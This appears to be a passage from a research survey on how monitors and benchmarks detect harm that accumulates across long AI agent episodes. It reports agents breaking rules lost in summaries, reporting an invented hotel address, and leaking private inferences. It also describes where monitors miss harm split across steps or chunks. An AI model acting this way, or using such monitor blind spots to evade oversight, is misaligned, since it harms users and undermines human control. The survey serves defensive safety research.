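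Summaries need exact numbers for a judge to detect budget-style harm, because "issued several small refunds" could describe a total of $200 or $800. *AgentEHR* (2026), a study of models that work with patients' records, similarly advises that medical summaries keep an abnormal reading's exact value instead of just calling it "abnormal".

Good summarising instructions are harder to write for combination harm, because nobody can tell yet which facts will matter. *Slipstream* (2026) points out that simple rules, such as dropping the oldest messages, are unreliable because they can discard those facts.

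*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured such losses in the summaries that agents write for themselves when their context windows fill up. In 44 real coding sessions, users had set 269 constraints, and the next summary dropped 19% of them. It dropped only 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 36.8% of the limits on what the agent should leave alone, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

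They also tested agents on programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the agents were told to preserve constraints. Each new summary drew on the previous one, so a lost rule could not come back. Part of the increase may reflect a change in the mix of models, since those that summarised more often contributed more of the late summaries.

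A monitor summarises to find harm rather than to continue a task, so it may lose different facts than an agent does, and at different rates. But any monitor that keeps rewriting one running summary risks the same build-up of losses. Anthropic's two-stage design limits this risk because the model writes every first-stage summary from the original text.

Losing a rule can be as damaging as losing an event. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to do something that would break it. No model broke its rule while the rule was visible. After one summarising step, the models broke it in 30% of 189 episodes. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

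Here the agents lost the rule, but a judge that reads a summary without it can't recognise a violation either. In these tests, Chen brought violations back to zero by copying the rules word for word next to each summary, which took about 47 tokens. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) similarly recommends taking standing rules from their source after every summary. A monitor's second stage should therefore receive the user's instructions, and any later changes to them, in the user's own words.

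### A test on computer-using agents

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, tried the two-stage design on single episodes. Their benchmark, CUAHarm, includes 52 harmful computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall, with a limit of 15 steps each. The ordinary monitor judged the agent's behaviour at every step, and they counted an episode as flagged if it raised an alarm at any step. The alternative, which followed Anthropic's method, summarised the interactions and then combined the summaries into an overall report.

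In the first version of the paper, monitors had an average accuracy of 72%, and summaries improved this by at most 4 percentage points. The revised version reports a gain of up to 13%. It describes no change to the summarising method, but adds Claude 4 Sonnet, a newer model, as both a monitor and an agent.

The revised test compared two monitors on the same Claude 4 Sonnet agent, and summaries helped the Claude 4 Sonnet monitor more than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet monitor. This suggests that a stronger monitor makes better use of summaries. The new agent may also have contributed to the difference between the two versions of the test, because its behaviour may be easier to summarise.

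With only 52 tasks, a gain of 4 points means two more episodes caught, which could easily be chance, and a gain of 13 points means seven more. Without summaries, the Claude 4 Sonnet monitor caught 40 of the 52.

Tian and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for their monitors. A monitor that flagged every episode would score 100% on these tasks, so summaries may have raised the score partly by making the monitor more likely to flag any episode, harmful or not. The episodes were also short, and the user's request was harmful from the start, so the test provides little evidence about harm that builds up over hundreds of steps.

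They also found that Claude 4 Sonnet, acting as the monitor, caught 77% of harmful episodes when it saw the task instruction and the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, and 62% when it saw only the actions. The 62% figure leaves out episodes in which the agent refused immediately. Copying a folder of pictures, for example, may be a backup or preparation for theft, and the commands can be identical, so a summary that lists only actions loses the difference.

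### Learning what to keep

*TRACE* lets training decide what to keep, and its final judge still reads the full transcript. It is unrelated to TraCeS and TRACES, the methods for learning costs and estimating risk. It works in three steps:

1. A language model called the Compressor reads the transcript, followed by 16 extra tokens whose content the method learns. These tokens come last, so the model can draw on any part of the transcript when it processes them.
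2. The model's internal activations at the 16 tokens form the *evidence state*, which consists of 16 lists of numbers.
3. A second language model, the Reader, reads the transcript followed by the evidence state and estimates the probability that the episode is unsafe.

Each training episode has one label, safe or unsafe, and training uses the same standard loss that Chirra and colleagues first tried on segments. The loss depends on the Reader's verdict but also adjusts the Compressor, which learns to keep whatever improves that verdict without anyone having to specify which facts matter.

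The evidence state is small, but both models still have to read the full transcript. The experiments limited transcripts to 32,000 tokens, and the method used about twice as much memory as an ordinary trained judge. For an episode of 500,000 tokens, a developer would still have to split the transcript or use models with much larger context windows.

The table shows accuracy on three collections of agent episodes, with every method using Qwen3-8B as the underlying model. The fine-tuned judge was trained on the same labels but without an evidence state. AgentAuditor looks up safety guidelines while judging, and MAGE updates a written memory of 512 tokens as it reads.

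| Method | ASSEBench | Pre-Ex-Bench | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned judge | 80.2% | 90.5% | 92.4% |
| AgentAuditor | 80.8% | 69.8% | 78.6% |
| MAGE | 83.1% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| *TRACE* | 91.6% | 92.1% | 93.4% |

The gain on ASSEBench is substantial, with recall per episode of 87%, compared with 81% for MAGE and 64% for the fine-tuned judge. The other two gains are small. R-Judge has about 85 test episodes, so a lead of 0.8 points is less than one episode. Its episodes are also short, averaging two or three turns. In additional tests with two smaller or older models, the fine-tuned judge did better on R-Judge, by 7 and 10 points.

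Removing the evidence state cut accuracy on R-Judge from 93.4% to 47.9%. That drop exaggerates the state's importance, because training had changed only the Reader's final layer. A fully trained judge reached 92.4% without an evidence state.

In a more informative experiment, the researchers gave the Reader the evidence state from a different episode with the same label and a similar length, and accuracy on Pre-Ex-Bench fell from 92.1% to 82.5%. The swap should have made little difference if the evidence state contained only a verdict, so the state seems to hold information about the particular episode.

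### Longer texts and scattered evidence

To test the effect of length, the researchers took 200 texts of more than 8,000 words from the LongSafety collection. They ranked each text's paragraphs by relevance to the safety problem, then built increasingly long versions, adding the most relevant paragraphs first. As the texts grew to full length, the safety rate, LongSafety's measure of performance, fell from about 79% to 76% for *TRACE* and from about 78% to 55% for MAGE.

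Because the sorting puts the most important paragraphs together at the beginning, this tests whether a method can cope with added material of little relevance, but not whether it can connect distant events. The order also puts MAGE at a disadvantage, because it reads the important parts first and may then overwrite its memory of them as it reads thousands of less relevant words. Even the longest texts in such a test are far shorter than many coding agents' transcripts.

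A separate test with LongSafety texts comes closer to combination harm. The researchers sorted the texts by how the evidence was spread and excluded any that fitted more than one category. The table shows the share of unsafe texts that each method flagged.

| Where the evidence was | MAGE | *TRACE* |
|---|---|---|
| In a few risky passages among harmless ones | 50% | 61% |
| In an early clue and a much later consequence | 36% | 63% |
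| In passages that are unsafe only together | 33% | 61% |

The advantage was greatest when a judge had to connect separate passages, which supports choosing what to keep after reading everything. But the method still missed about two in five unsafe texts of each kind.

The method also missed some simple combinations in agent episodes. In one episode, a user asked the agent to find all patients with Huntington's disease and email their information to a doctor. The agent searched the medical records and sent the list without checking whether the doctor was entitled to see it. Searching and emailing are both routine, and the method judged the episode safe.

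### Tracing a mistake

The three monitors differ in what reaches the final judge, and this affects how easily a developer can investigate a missed harm.

| Monitor | What it keeps for the final judgement | Who decides what matters | How to trace an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumers and colleagues | Short summaries of interactions, with citations to the originals | The developer's instructions and the summarising model | Follow the citations and read a random sample of other interactions |
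| Tian and colleagues | Summaries within one episode and a report that combines them | The developer's instructions and the summarising model | Compare the summaries with the logged actions |
| *TRACE* | The full transcript and 16 lists of numbers | Training on labelled episodes | Run indirect tests, such as swapping evidence states |

If a monitor that uses written summaries misses the leak through the shared folder, the developer can look for the folder's name in the two relevant summaries. If either summary lacks the name, the first stage left it out, and the developer can tell the summariser to record every change to who can access what. If both summaries mention the folder, the second stage failed to connect them.

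*AgentEHR* uses a language model for this kind of investigation. The model receives the correct answer, the original record and the summary, looks for important details that the summary lost or distorted, and turns its findings into general rules for future summaries. The method requires the correct answer, so a developer could apply it only to harms that somebody had already discovered.

With *TRACE*, the developer can add the missed episode to the training data but can't read the evidence state to find out which fact it lacked. *TRACE* acknowledges that this can make auditing harder when the stakes are high. A person can still establish what the agent did from the full transcript, but not why the monitor missed it.

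## How benchmarks measure harm across an episode

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with known answers. It can test whether a judge detects cumulative harm only if it contains such harm. To test for harm like the billing leak, with its shared folder at step 12 and saved customer list at step 47, a benchmark needs episodes in which each step would pass if judged alone. A developer can check this by showing a competent judge each step on its own and discarding the episode if the judge objects to any of them. Without this check, a high score may only mean that the judge is good at spotting single bad steps.

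Each harmful episode also needs a harmless match, such as the same job with the list saved in a private folder. Without one, a judge can score well just by recognising risky topics, much as the kind of task alone predicted most violations in SafetyDrift's traces. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, make some of their matches by cutting a harmful transcript at a chosen point and adding an ending in which the agent refuses. A judge can then tell the two versions apart only by what the agent does after the cut.

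A benchmark for cumulative harm needs episodes long enough for the two steps that combine to cause the harm to fall in different chunks. It also needs labels for both the whole episode and the individual steps. If an agent's billing job includes a leak, for example, a judge that flags the job might have objected to the leak or to something harmless, and step labels are needed to tell which.

### What the benchmarks contain

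The table compares four benchmarks for judges of agent transcripts. Balanced accuracy is again the average of the scores on harmful and harmless cases.

| Benchmark | Episodes | Length | Source | Labels | Best 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 564 | 5.4 steps on average | Records of agents at work, annotated by people | Whole episode, with a description of the risk | 93.4% accuracy (*TRACE*, after training) |
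| ATBench | 1,000 | 9.0 turns on average | Synthetic | Whole episode, with the type of risk | 76.7% F1 (GPT-5.4) |
| HINTBench | 596 | 24.0 steps on average | 536 synthetic, 60 reconstructed from audits of office agents | Whole episode and risky steps | 84.5% accuracy (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| TraceSafe | Over 1,000 | Varies, with some of 15 steps or more | Successful agent runs with one harmful edit | The edited step | 83.6% balanced accuracy (Qwen3-14B) |

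The benchmarks use different measures, so their scores cannot be used to rank them by difficulty. *R-Judge* (2024) tested 11 models and found that their awareness of risk was far from perfect. The much higher score in the table comes from a judge trained for the task and tested on only about 85 of the episodes.

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) includes safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario for many of its episodes. Some episodes have a delayed trigger, an early step that looks harmless but becomes dangerous several turns later. Five reviewers checked the whole set and corrected five of the safe or unsafe labels. But the benchmark doesn't label individual steps, so it can't show whether a judge connected the early step to the later one.

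*HINTBench* starts from safe synthetic episodes and inserts one to three failures into each. In one example, the agent looks up the addresses of three hotels, one lookup fails, and the agent reports an invented address for that hotel. The judge has to remember the failed lookup, but the invented address is wrong as soon as the agent reports it. This tests whether a judge uses earlier context to recognise a bad step, which is easier than recognising harm that arises only from the combination of several steps that are each acceptable on their own.

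*TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) took successful runs by five models and used code to make one controlled change to each, such as passing a secret key to a weather tool. Each run was cut off at the changed step. This makes the step labels very reliable, but the benchmark contains no cumulative harm. The best judge reached only 62.8% balanced accuracy when it had to answer "safe" or "unsafe". The 83.6% in the table comes from a test in which judges chose between "benign" and four named kinds of risk.

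Accuracy on TraceSafe was higher for runs of 15 or more steps than for runs of about five. Chen and colleagues suggest that the agent's behaviour is easier to see in longer runs because the fixed tool descriptions take up a smaller share of the text. Cutting the text off right after the harmful step may also help, because monitors of very long transcripts notice harm most easily at the end.

The biggest gap in these benchmarks is that their episodes are short. An average ATBench episode has about 4,000 tokens, so a monitor that reads 50,000-token chunks would see it all in one chunk. Even HINTBench episodes would usually be cut only once with 20-step chunks. The scores therefore measure how well judges combine evidence within a chunk, and give almost no information about how well they detect harm that crosses chunk boundaries.

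### When most of the test episodes are harmful

The main HINTBench results cover its 536 synthetic episodes, of which 400 are risky, so a judge that always answers "risky" would be right 74.6% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 84.5%, only about ten points better, and people trained on the labelling rules scored 93.1%.

One specialised safety model, AgentDoG-Qwen-7B, had an accuracy of 73.3%. Judging by its published scores, it flagged about 383 of the 400 risky episodes but also wrongly flagged about 126 of the 136 safe ones. Its F1 score on risky episodes was 84.3%, slightly below the 85.5% that a model would get by labelling every episode "risky".

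*HINTBench* therefore also reports macro-F1, which averages the F1 score for finding risky episodes with the F1 score for finding safe ones. The judge that always answers "risky" gets 85.5% on the first and zero on the second, for a macro-F1 of about 43%, compared with 80.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Other test sets are even more lopsided. *RePolicy* (2026), which compares safety judges on six benchmarks, used a different HINTBench split in which 583 of 709 episodes were unsafe, so always answering "unsafe" would score 82%. It also used 2,653 episodes from *AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark whose steps look plausible locally but together serve a harmful objective. These episodes are close to combination harm, but all of them were unsafe, so they can be used to measure recall but not false alarms.

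Even when a benchmark has about as many safe episodes as unsafe ones, a judge can get a high F1 while flagging many of the safe ones. ATBench has 497 unsafe episodes and 503 safe ones, and flagging all of them gives an F1 of 66.4%. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, 76.7%, but its published scores imply that it flagged about 40% of the safe episodes. Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 of 74.9% and flagged about 18% of them. A developer whose staff have to review every alarm would probably prefer Gemini 3 Flash, even though it caught only 71% of unsafe episodes, compared with 87% for GPT-5.4.

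Harmful episodes are much rarer in actual use than in any of these benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores on HINTBench imply that it flagged about 87.5% of harmful episodes and about 24% of harmless ones, and that 91% of its alarms were correct. If a company ran 10,000 episodes and 1% were harmful, a judge with the same rates would flag about 88 of the 100 harmful episodes and 2,400 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 3.5% of its alarms would be correct.

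Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 because it changes with the share of harmful episodes even when the monitor stays the same. They instead report recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, which a developer can apply to any mix of harmful and harmless episodes. Their ceiling of 10% per episode is still high, because it would allow 990 false alarms in the same company.

### Finding the risky step

On HINTBench, judges must also list the risky steps. An answer is correct if it is within three steps of the labelled one, so if the risky step is 12, any answer from 9 to 15 counts. In a 24-step episode, a single random guess would fall in such a range up to 29% of the time.

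Even with this allowance, finding the step is much harder than judging the episode.

| Task on HINTBench | Trained people | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the episode risky? (accuracy) | 93.1% | 84.5% |
| Which steps are risky? (F1) | 89.6% | 59.4% |
| Which steps, and which of 12 types of failure? (F1) | 73.2% | 36.1% |

The model trails people by about 9 points on the first task and 30 on the second. No other model in the main comparison found the steps more accurately. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the third task, at 36.7%. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to high made little difference, as its F1 for finding steps rose by about two points and its macro-F1 for judging episodes fell by about four.

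One explanation is that a judge can get the episode right for the wrong reason. If it flags the hotel episode because of one of the successful lookups, it may name the wrong step. A judge can also reach the right verdict from one of several clues, while the second task requires it to find every risky step. The mistake may also come long before its consequences, so a judge that detects the damage still has to trace it to the cause.

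Combination harm may not be traceable to a single step. In the billing job, labelling only step 47 ignores the role of the shared folder, while labelling only step 12 penalises a judge for failing to predict what the agent would do 35 steps later. A better label would list both steps and mark step 47 as the one that completes the leak. HINTBench can mark several steps as risky, but its labels do not show which steps are harmful only together.

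Base rates also make accuracy misleading for single steps. In HINTBench, 978 of roughly 14,300 steps are risky, so a judge that called every step safe would be right about 93% of the time but miss every risky one. On the benchmark's whole episodes, accuracy instead favors a judge that calls everything risky.

Step-level benchmarks also differ in how much of the episode's history they give the judge. According to *StepGuard* (2026), TS-Bench, the test set from *ToolSafe* (2026), provides the available tools, the history so far and one proposed action. A good score shows that a judge can assess a step when it has the whole history, but not that it could do so from a chunk or a summary.

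### Whether the alarm comes in time

*HINTBench* also approximates live monitoring by cutting each of the 400 risky episodes just after its first risky action and mixing them with 400 unfinished safe ones. Judging from its scores, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged about 161 of the risky episodes when they were cut short, compared with about 350 when it saw them in full. Some of the difference is expected, because a complete episode may contain further failures and their consequences. But a developer who chose a live monitor by its score on complete episodes would greatly overestimate how well it performs live.

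*PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a monitor intervenes at the right time. Each of its 1,139 synthetic episodes has two labels, one for the turn with the first visible sign of danger and one for the turn at which continuing would cause irreversible harm. In one episode, the first label marks the appearance of a tag that identifies some files as critical, and the second marks the agent's command to delete them without confirmation. A monitor succeeds if it stops the agent between these points and identifies the specific risk.

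The best of 16 models, GPT-4o, did so in 40.7% of episodes. It stopped the agent before any sign of danger in 31%, and too late in under 1%. Across all models, 47% of episodes ended in a premature stop. Every episode contains a hazard, so premature stops are the benchmark's only measure of false alarms.

GPT-4o also wrote the first version of the labels, which may have helped its score, although a second model and human reviewers checked them. When Sun and colleagues replaced words that signal danger with neutral ones, the open-weight models lost most of their ability to intervene in time. Those models had apparently reacted more to alarming words than to the agent's actions.

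### Harmful tasks in harmless-looking parts

One way to create test episodes with harmless-looking steps is to split a harmful instruction into parts. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, a 2025 workshop paper, did this with 50 tasks. Leading models reached up to 86% accuracy in telling malicious from harmless intentions, but they were significantly less accurate when judging the parts than when judging the original instruction.

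Pramod and colleagues later built a larger test, with 582 harmful tasks split into parts and 583 harmless ones. Their best monitors reached an AUC of 0.95, which means they would score a randomly chosen harmful transcript higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 95% of the time. This figure is not comparable with the earlier 86%, because it is a different measure and the monitors could also read what the agent did in response.

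The researchers also marked a *harm window* in each transcript, from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful to the action that achieves the harmful goal. In one transcript, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. An alarm at message 1 would stop the agent before it had done anything wrong, and an alarm at message 71 could not prevent the harm. This divides ordinary recall into three parts:

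share flagged = share flagged too early + share flagged in the window + share flagged too late.

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 kinds of monitor, and all of them did poorly at raising the first alarm inside the window for tasks split into parts, even though half of these windows were about ten messages or longer. A high AUC therefore shows that the transcripts contain enough evidence to separate harmful tasks from harmless ones, but it doesn't show that a monitor would raise an alarm at the right time.

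### Private facts that emerge from several sources

The most direct evidence that harmless pieces can combine into harm comes from TOP-Bench, a privacy benchmark described in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The paper's running example is an employee who asks an agent to prepare an expense report for a manager. The bank statement shows a restaurant bill, the calendar shows lunch with Jason M., the contact list identifies him as a recruiter at a competitor, and the search history includes a question about non-compete clauses. The agent combines these details and tells the manager that the employee may be looking for another job.

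Each test case has to meet three conditions:

1. The conclusion is sensitive.
2. No single tool result is enough to support it.
3. Two or more tool results together are enough.

Most benchmarks of cumulative harm don't check for the second condition. To build a case, the researchers start with the private conclusion and divide the evidence for it into two to five fragments. They put each fragment into a different tool's result, along with information that the job requires, and then write an innocent request that needs all of those results. Language models check each case against the conditions. People who reviewed a 30% sample agreed with the models' assessments 94% of the time.

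The benchmark has 1,000 cases. In each one, the agent chooses from six tools, reads stored results from the tools it chose, and writes an answer. The task never requires the private conclusion, so a safe answer always exists. In the 2026 revision of the study, six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and revealed the private conclusion in 88.6%. GPT-5.4 had the lowest disclosure rate, at 86.4%.

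Leakage rose with the number of results that the agent had to combine, from 78.7% with two to 93.4% with five, even though a conclusion that depends on more fragments might seem harder to reach. In tests with two of the models, leakage stayed at about 85.5% when the researchers removed the irrelevant tools, and again when the agent collected the results one by one instead of receiving them all at once.

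Qiao and colleagues tried instructing agents to disclose only what the task required, consider the recipient, or follow privacy law. They also trained one model, Qwen3-32B, on examples of safe and unsafe answers and tested it on 500 new cases. For each setting, the table shows the instruction that reduced leakage most.

| Setting | Tasks completed | Private conclusion revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Four models without reasoning | 97.8% | 89.4% |
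| The same, with the best instruction | 98.7% | 86.7% |
| Four models with reasoning | 97.9% | 81.4% |
| The same, with the best instruction | 94.2% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B on the new cases | 98.8% | 78.4% |
| The same, with the best instruction | 97.8% | 74.0% |
| The same, after training | 97.4% | 64.8% |

Training reduced leaks in Qwen3-32B more than instructions did, with little loss of useful work, but the model still leaked in almost two-thirds of the new cases.

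TOP-Bench tests agents, not monitors. Under the second condition, no single tool result reveals the conclusion, so a monitor that checked each result separately would not find it. But the agent states the conclusion in its answer, so a judge that read only the user's request and the answer might catch the leak in a single step. The billing leak is harder to catch because neither the shared folder nor the saved list reveals it alone. The leakage rates come from cases designed to elicit this mistake, so they do not measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

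### Do synthetic transcripts predict performance on real ones?

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 study by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examined how Anthropic and OpenAI test the monitors that review their internal agents' finished transcripts. Both companies construct transcripts of the harmful things a misaligned model might do, then check whether the monitor flags them. GovAI points out that the resulting figures are informative only if the constructed transcripts resemble real attacks.

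It also found that the published figures cover only part of the process. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the constructed transcripts, but later filters can discard a flagged transcript before a person sees it. If the monitor flags 95% of attacks, the filters keep 80% of those, and reviewers recognise 90% of what reaches them, the company would catch about 68% of attacks (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9). OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. This is reassuring about obvious misbehaviour, but it is little evidence about subtle misbehaviour if employees notice only the obvious cases.

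GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of activity they monitor, the share of constructed attacks that reach reviewers, the share that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection. Outsiders could use these figures to calculate recall for the whole process, though only on constructed attacks.

HINTBench includes both synthetic episodes and 60 reconstructed ones, which follow patterns that auditors found in real office agents, with identifying details removed or rewritten. ShieldAgent, a specialised safety model, had a macro-F1 of 53% on the synthetic episodes and about 78% on the reconstructed ones, where it tied for first place with GPT-5.5. A developer relying on the synthetic results would have rejected it. The ranking is unstable with only 30 risky and 30 safe reconstructed episodes, and the two sets contain different mixes of cases. The comparison is therefore a reason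 for caution about synthetic tests, but it doesn't measure how well they predict performance on more realistic episodes.

How researchers select episodes can also make a benchmark easier than real work. Three people reviewed 1,147 candidate episodes for HINTBench and disagreed on 331. The benchmark excludes those, which makes its labels more reliable but removes the borderline cases that a monitor would meet in practice. The same selection also raises the human score of 93.1%.

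A developer can supplement constructed episodes with real incidents, as OpenAI did when it replayed cases from its long-running model. Those cases are realistic, but they include only incidents that someone had already noticed, so they leave out any that both the staff and the monitor missed.

### No benchmark for harm that passes a limit gradually

No public benchmark appears to test whether a judge can detect budget-style harm in the strict sense, meaning that an agent gradually exceeds a stated numerical limit. ATBench, HINTBench, TraceSafe and TOP-Bench have no labels for running totals. Yang and colleagues' transcripts with split payments come close, but the monitors gave one suspicion rating per transcript and did not have to identify the step at which a total became too high.

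Some tests set numerical limits for other purposes. Low and colleagues, for example, used a hidden cost limit to test how well agents learn. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trains agents to finish within a given number of steps and allows them to exceed it in 5% of cases. This limit covers the agent's own use of resources, and exceeding it harms nobody else.

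*Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets and tests software meant to enforce a spending cap. One version estimated the price of each call too roughly and exceeded the cap by 53% with one provider and 68% with another. A version with a more careful estimate never exceeded the cap, because it refused every call that would have done so. Checking against the remaining budget therefore depends on estimating the next step's cost accurately. The paper tests this only in ordinary code, not in a judge that reads transcripts.

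A benchmark for judges would be fairly easy to build. If total refunds were limited to $500, one episode could contain twelve refunds of $40, totaling $480, and a matching episode could contain thirteen, totaling $520. A program could calculate the correct verdict and the step where the violation occurs, so nobody would have to label the episodes by hand. A developer could vary the refund amounts, the routine work between refunds and the distance from the limit to test whether a judge tracks the total or just flags episodes with many refunds.

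## What strict local limits cost

A developer can make local checks stricter by lowering the limit on each step or by having the monitor stop the agent on weaker evidence. Both changes can prevent harm, but they can also block useful work. A lower limit forbids some episodes that are safe overall but exceed the limit on individual steps, and a monitor that acts on weaker evidence stops more harmless episodes by mistake.

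### Safe episodes with uneven costs

Suppose the billing fault overcharged ten customers by $10 each and two by $150 each. The refunds come to $400, which is within the $500 limit. A cap of $25 per refund would keep twenty refunds within the limit, but here it blocks both large ones. The agent pays back only $100, and the two customers who lost the most get nothing. A judge that keeps a running total allows all twelve refunds and leaves $100 of the limit unused.

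Dividing a risk limit equally between time steps is wasteful, as the equal caps were in Chow and colleagues' grid experiment. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) tests a method for planning movements under random disturbances, with a permitted failure probability of 3%. The true probability of failure was far below 3% when every time step had an equal share of the risk, and very close to 3% when the method moved risk between steps.

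Caps on single actions can also fail to limit total losses. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated fifty purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000, for a company willing to risk losing $250,000 in a day. When a price alert prompted all the agents to buy, every order was within the cap, but losses exceeded the daily limit in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times that limit. With a thousand agents, losses reached 48 times the limit. A running budget shared by all the agents kept losses within the limit in every run.

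### When the budget runs out early

Limiting the running total also has a weakness, because the money goes to whoever comes first. If the limit is $500 and the agent makes twelve refunds of $40, it has $20 left when it finds a customer whom the company overcharged by $150. The thirteen refunds would total $630, so the agent can't make them all, but this limit makes it refuse the latest request rather than the least important ones.

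In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, a budget equal to the loss limit let through all the routine purchases before the price alert but only 14% of those during the rush. A larger budget let through more purchases during the rush, but budgets above 1.5 times the limit increased the risk of excessive losses.

Some of these refusals happened because the system estimated losses cautiously. The average purchase lost 25% of its value, but the system counted 52% against the limit, enough to cover all but the worst 5% of cases. When the limit was reached, the average total loss was therefore only 48% of it (25 ÷ 52). Counting the full value of every purchase would have wasted more of the limit, cutting the total purchases allowed from about $480,000 to $250,000. But even 52% can be too low if one event makes many purchases lose value together.

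### Ways to divide a budget

A developer can protect later work by setting aside part of the budget. The table applies five rules to the same refunds, with the ten small ones first. The equal shares are sized for a job that may need twenty refunds.

| Rule | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of $25 | Blocks both large refunds | Forbids any large refund |
| Equal shares, with unused money carried forward | Allows one large refund | Allows neither if the large refunds come first |
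| Running total of $500 | Allows all twelve | Early refunds can use up everything |
| Shares by expected need, with $150 for small refunds and $350 for large ones | Allows all twelve | Blocks some safe jobs with an unusual mix |
| Running total of $350, with a reserve of $150 that needs approval | Allows all twelve, one of them after approval | Needs a person to decide |

*Distributionally Robust RRT with Risk Allocation* (2022) presents a method for planning a robot's route that divides the permitted risk equally among stretches and carries any unused risk forward. This is less cautious than fixed equal shares, but it doesn't help if the hardest stretch comes first, because there is no unused risk to carry forward yet.

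A starting allowance helps with that. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) limits the risk up to time *T* to a fixed amount plus a rate multiplied by *T*. For the refunds, the limit could be $200 plus $15 for each refund requested so far, which reaches $500 at the twentieth request. It allows one of the two $150 refunds whether they come first or last.

Setting shares by expected need works well if the forecast is good. With the shares in the table, a job with three refunds of $150 and four of $10 would have a safe total of $490, but the third large refund would push spending past the $350 share. The agent may not be the best forecaster. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading agents to predict at each step how much more of a budget they would need. Agents that were better at the tasks were only somewhat better at these predictions, with a correlation of about 0.35.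 Records of similar past jobs may be a safer basis for the forecast.

Dividing the same total risk differently among steps changes how the agent behaves. In *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026), a controller planned four steps ahead under a fixed total risk. Giving later steps a smaller share of that risk than earlier ones, rather than dividing it equally, reduced the controller's average usable control input by 29% and reduced violations from 1.2% to 0.25%.

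A reserve doesn't require a forecast of each kind of refund, but somebody has to decide what justifies using it. If the reserve is part of the $500, the total still can't exceed $500. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler instead propose letting a person or another authority approve exceptions, which the system records separately from the ordinary budget. This leaves the ordinary budget intact for other work, but each exception adds to the company's total risk.

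In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) instead describe a system that leaves room in the budget for unlikely, costly outcomes. Before each action, the system samples possible outcomes and averages the costliest ones, giving the most weight to the worst. It allows the action only if this average fits within the remaining budget. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of costing $400 and otherwise costs nothing. Its average cost is $4, but the unweighted average over the worst 5% of outcomes is $80. With $60 left, the action would pass a check on average cost but fail one on the worst outcomes. After an allowed action, the system subtracts only its actual cost from the budget.

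In one test, with Llama3-70B as the agent, this reduced the success rate of attacks through text the agent read from 45.5% to 14.0%. Without attacks, the agent completed about as many tasks as before (58% against 56%).

### Harmless work stopped by mistake

Even a well-chosen limit causes unnecessary stops if the monitor makes mistakes. Suppose the monitor checks each episode at 50 steps and wrongly stops 2% of harmless steps, with independent errors. Only 36% of harmless episodes would then finish without interruption. For 95% to finish uninterrupted, the false-alarm rate per step would have to fall to about 0.1%. The same calculation applies to 50 separately scored chunks.

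The effect of these mistakes depends on what happens after an alarm. If a block ends the job, 64% of harmless jobs fail. If the agent can try another way, it makes an average of one extra attempt per episode under the same monitor.

A *pause for approval* stops the work until somebody answers. If an agent runs overnight unattended, one false alarm at the start could waste the whole night.

A *flag for later review* doesn't delay the agent, but it takes up reviewers' time. With an average of one false flag per episode and five minutes per review, reviewing the flags from 1,000 harmless episodes would take about 83 hours. A flag also can't undo harm that has already happened. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested a related design that stopped all purchasing once observed losses reached the limit. When reports of losses arrived 50 time steps late, the final losses were 2.2 times the limit.

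OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, combines blocks with pauses. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain that Codex works inside a sandbox and that a second agent reviews any action that would reach outside it. They give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

- 9,280 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.
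- The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven.
- After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue.
- After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three. The reviewer approved 99.1% of a separate sample of actions that users had approved. It denied 90.3% of constructed cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions, for example by weakening security settings.

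These rates are per reviewed action, so they are not directly comparable with Anthropic's rates for auto mode. Some of the refusals in OpenAI's 0.9% may have been correct, because a user's approval does not prove that an action was safe. The reviewer never sees actions inside the sandbox, so it would miss a harmful combination of actions that happens entirely there.

### Approval fatigue

Asking a person about more actions can make each answer less reliable. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

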